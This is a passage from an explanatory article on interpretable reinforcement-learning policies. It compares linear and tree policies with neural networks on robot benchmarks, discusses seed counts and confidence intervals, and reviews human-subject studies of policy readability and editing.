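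action = W × state + b

W is a table of weights with a row for each motor and a column for each measurement, and b is a fixed list of numbers.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies with an even simpler method. It picks a small random change to all the weights, tries both the change and its opposite, and moves the weights toward the one that scores higher, in proportion to the difference in score. If the change earns 120 points and its opposite earns 100, the difference is 20 and the weights move in the direction of the change. Each update combines many of these comparisons.

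The table shows the linear policies' scores beside those of neural networks trained with two standard algorithms, TRPO and SAC. The two pairs of columns come from different experiments, so only scores within a pair are comparable. The SAC scores are approximate.

| Robot | Linear, 2017 | Network, TRPO | Linear, 2018 | Network, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 | – | – |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,306 | 3,000 |
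| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 | 5,024 | 11,500 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,594 | 4,205 | 3,500 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 | 2,072 | 2,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 | – | – |

The 2017 policies scored within 14% of the network on five robots and far above it on Swimmer. In 2018, Mania and colleagues' linear policies beat SAC on two of four robots, but scored less than half as much as SAC on HalfCheetah. Mania and colleagues also trained a linear policy for Humanoid that averaged over 11,500, the highest score reported until then.

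A linear policy isn't necessarily easy to understand. HalfCheetah has 17 measurements and 6 motors, so W contains 102 weights.

### Strong policies or easy benchmarks

The results could mean that simple policies are surprisingly strong or that the benchmarks were easy, and Rajeswaran and colleagues leaned toward easy benchmarks. The robots always started in nearly the same position, so a policy only had to learn one repeating movement. A small push could make the trained walker fall, and it couldn't get up again.

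The scoring also made some policies look better than they were. The Humanoid task gives 5 points for every step without a fall, so a policy that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps gets almost 5,000. Much of a score of 6,440 could therefore come from staying upright, but this doesn't explain the later score of 11,500.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then made the walker's task harder by sometimes starting it on the ground. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than the neural network. The best policy passed the measurements through 500 random sine functions before applying its weights. So the harder task required a more flexible policy, but not a conventional neural network.

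Later results are mixed. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) reports that linear policies trained by imitation learned to move several of the same robots, but fell short on Ant and Humanoid within a reasonable training time. In the 2025 comparison, the distilled policies on average didn't match their teachers on the four robots.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) combines the two ideas in a tree with a short linear formula at the end of each branch. On a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, formulas with one measurement scored 190, those with two scored 258, and those with all eight scored 301. A score above 200 counts as a successful landing, so a designer could use two measurements and keep the formulas short.

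The same researchers simulated driving on a Michigan highway. A tree with 49 parameters scored 911, a neural network with 46 scored 907, and a network with 71,426 scored 897, so a small policy of either kind was evidently enough. In ten test episodes, the 49-parameter tree made no unsafe lane changes and the small network made 13, but a slightly smaller tree made 30.

These results show that a simple policy can match a deep network when the task has a few well-chosen inputs and a narrow range of situations. The gaps on HalfCheetah and the harder walker task are reasons not to expect this in general.

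### Why a tie is hard to prove

Mania and colleagues first trained each robot with three random seeds, as many researchers did, and then with 100. With 100, their method succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the robots but only 20% on Walker2d, and some Humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards. Researchers using only three seeds could easily have missed these failures and unusual gaits.

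Henderson and colleagues warned that results in deep reinforcement learning depend heavily on random seeds and settings. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues reexamined a set of Atari results. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once they accounted for uncertainty. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and an average that leaves out the best and worst quarter of runs. Kohler and colleagues used the tools from Agarwal and colleagues.

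More recent measurements show that three runs give an imprecise estimate of an agent's performance. For *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, researchers trained every agent 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two runs, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was misleadingly narrow because the first runs happened to agree.

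With intervals this wide, two agents can look equal when one is much worse. In these invented examples, scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 15:

| Runs per agent | Transparent agent | Opaque agent | Opaque agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 (71 to 109) | 100 (81 to 119) | 10 (−12 to 32) |
| 100 | 95 (92 to 98) | 100 (97 to 103) | 5 (1 to 9) |
| 100 | 99 (96 to 102) | 100 (97 to 103) | 1 (−3 to 5) |

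The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The two agents' intervals overlap in every row, but the conclusions differ. With five runs, the transparent agent could be anywhere from 12 points better to 32 points worse. With 100 runs and averages of 95 and 100, it is almost certainly worse.

To show that two agents are equal for practical purposes, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If they choose 6 points, only the last row shows a match, because its whole interval for the lead lies between −6 and 6.

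Few comparisons of transparent agents meet this standard. The SCoBots and INSIGHT experiments used three seeds each, which is too few to rule out that INSIGHT really performs worse than its neural baseline on the games where it scored slightly lower.

Testing one trained agent for more episodes doesn't solve this problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a paper about training language models, recommends treating each training run as one data point, however many times it is tested. Kohler and colleagues chose the best policy of each design and ran it for 100 new episodes. Their intervals for the trade-off therefore show how much each policy's score varies, but not how often training would produce a policy as good.

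### Baselines, inputs and choice of tasks

Even with enough runs, a poorly tuned baseline can make a new agent look good. In the *CRAX* experiments, changing one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three related algorithms' scores on one task from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a competing algorithm that had outscored them.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers agents that learn from fixed recordings, also reports that tuning can substantially improve published baselines and change their ranking. Its researchers released their trained policies, settings and code so that others can compare new methods with well-tuned baselines without repeating the work.

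Unequal inputs can also distort a comparison, as the 2025 re-examination of programs showed. Testing a control agent can reveal what caused a gain, as it did in StarCraft II.

Researchers can also choose tasks that suit their agent's design, perhaps without meaning to. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends developing an agent on one set of tasks and comparing it with others on a separate set. It also advises against relying on a single average across tasks, because the ranking of algorithms can change from one task to the next. In Kohler and colleagues' results, the ranking changed between LunarLander and Pong.

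### Whether people can follow a policy

In several experiments, people have had to work out what a given policy would do. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people traced CartPole policies written as a tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable. When they later saw the full network, they said they would have given up on it.

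Making the policy readable lowered performance on harder tasks. During training, the trees gave weighted answers instead of a plain yes or no. Converting the best LunarLander tree into an ordinary yes-or-no tree dropped its score from 98 to −88, while the CartPole tree's score barely fell.

Larger studies found similar advantages for readers. Twenty students in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) were more accurate and faster with trees than with neural networks. In the 2023 paper, 34 people who calculated the outputs of the highway driving policies were also more accurate and faster with trees. Writing the tree out as a paragraph worked about as well, but neither practice nor a picture of the traffic made people more accurate.

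This is good evidence that people can follow a small tree more easily than a network. But following a tree only requires comparing numbers, so people can do it without understanding the strategy. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to trace their Ms. Pac-Man tree, whose inputs have no known meaning. The printed questions don't seem to fit the printed tree, since the questions give values in the thousands, while the tree's worked example uses values below 12.

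In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend testing what people can do with an explanation, such as whether they can identify an agent's goal or say what would have to change for it to act differently. They warn that ratings alone show only what people think of an explanation.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, showed 231 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car and asked them to predict its next moves, before and after seeing an explanation. Each person received the same policy in one of four forms: a tree, a program, a basic text or a simplified text.

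People with the tree answered an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, but people rated the simplified text as more useful. The simplified text was relatively more helpful to those with little computer science experience, so the best format depends on the reader. No group saw a neural network, so the study doesn't compare readable policies with opaque ones.

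### Correcting a readable teammate

A person who understands an agent should also be able to fix it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested this with 50 people in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Some people had a teammate controlled by a decision tree, which they could edit between rounds.

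The researchers had made the trees as readable as they could. They used simple facts as inputs, such as what each player was holding, and whole steps as actions, such as "get an onion". They also removed branches the agent could never reach.

Teams that could edit their teammate's tree-based policy improved more than teams that could only read it. But teams with an opaque neural teammate still did better, and Paleja and colleagues found the neural agents easier to train. They describe this as a trade-off between explainability and ease of training.

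None of the trained teammates did as well as a simple, hand-programmed cooperative strategy. In the researchers' earlier trials, two programmed players scored 408 when they shared ingredients and 306 when each worked alone. Trained neural agents scored about as much as the programmed players working alone.

These tests of people share a weakness with the performance tests. Gombolay's research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology took part in all but the one by Qian and colleagues, and it also designed most of the trees. The Overcooked result is more convincing because it went against the design the researchers were developing.
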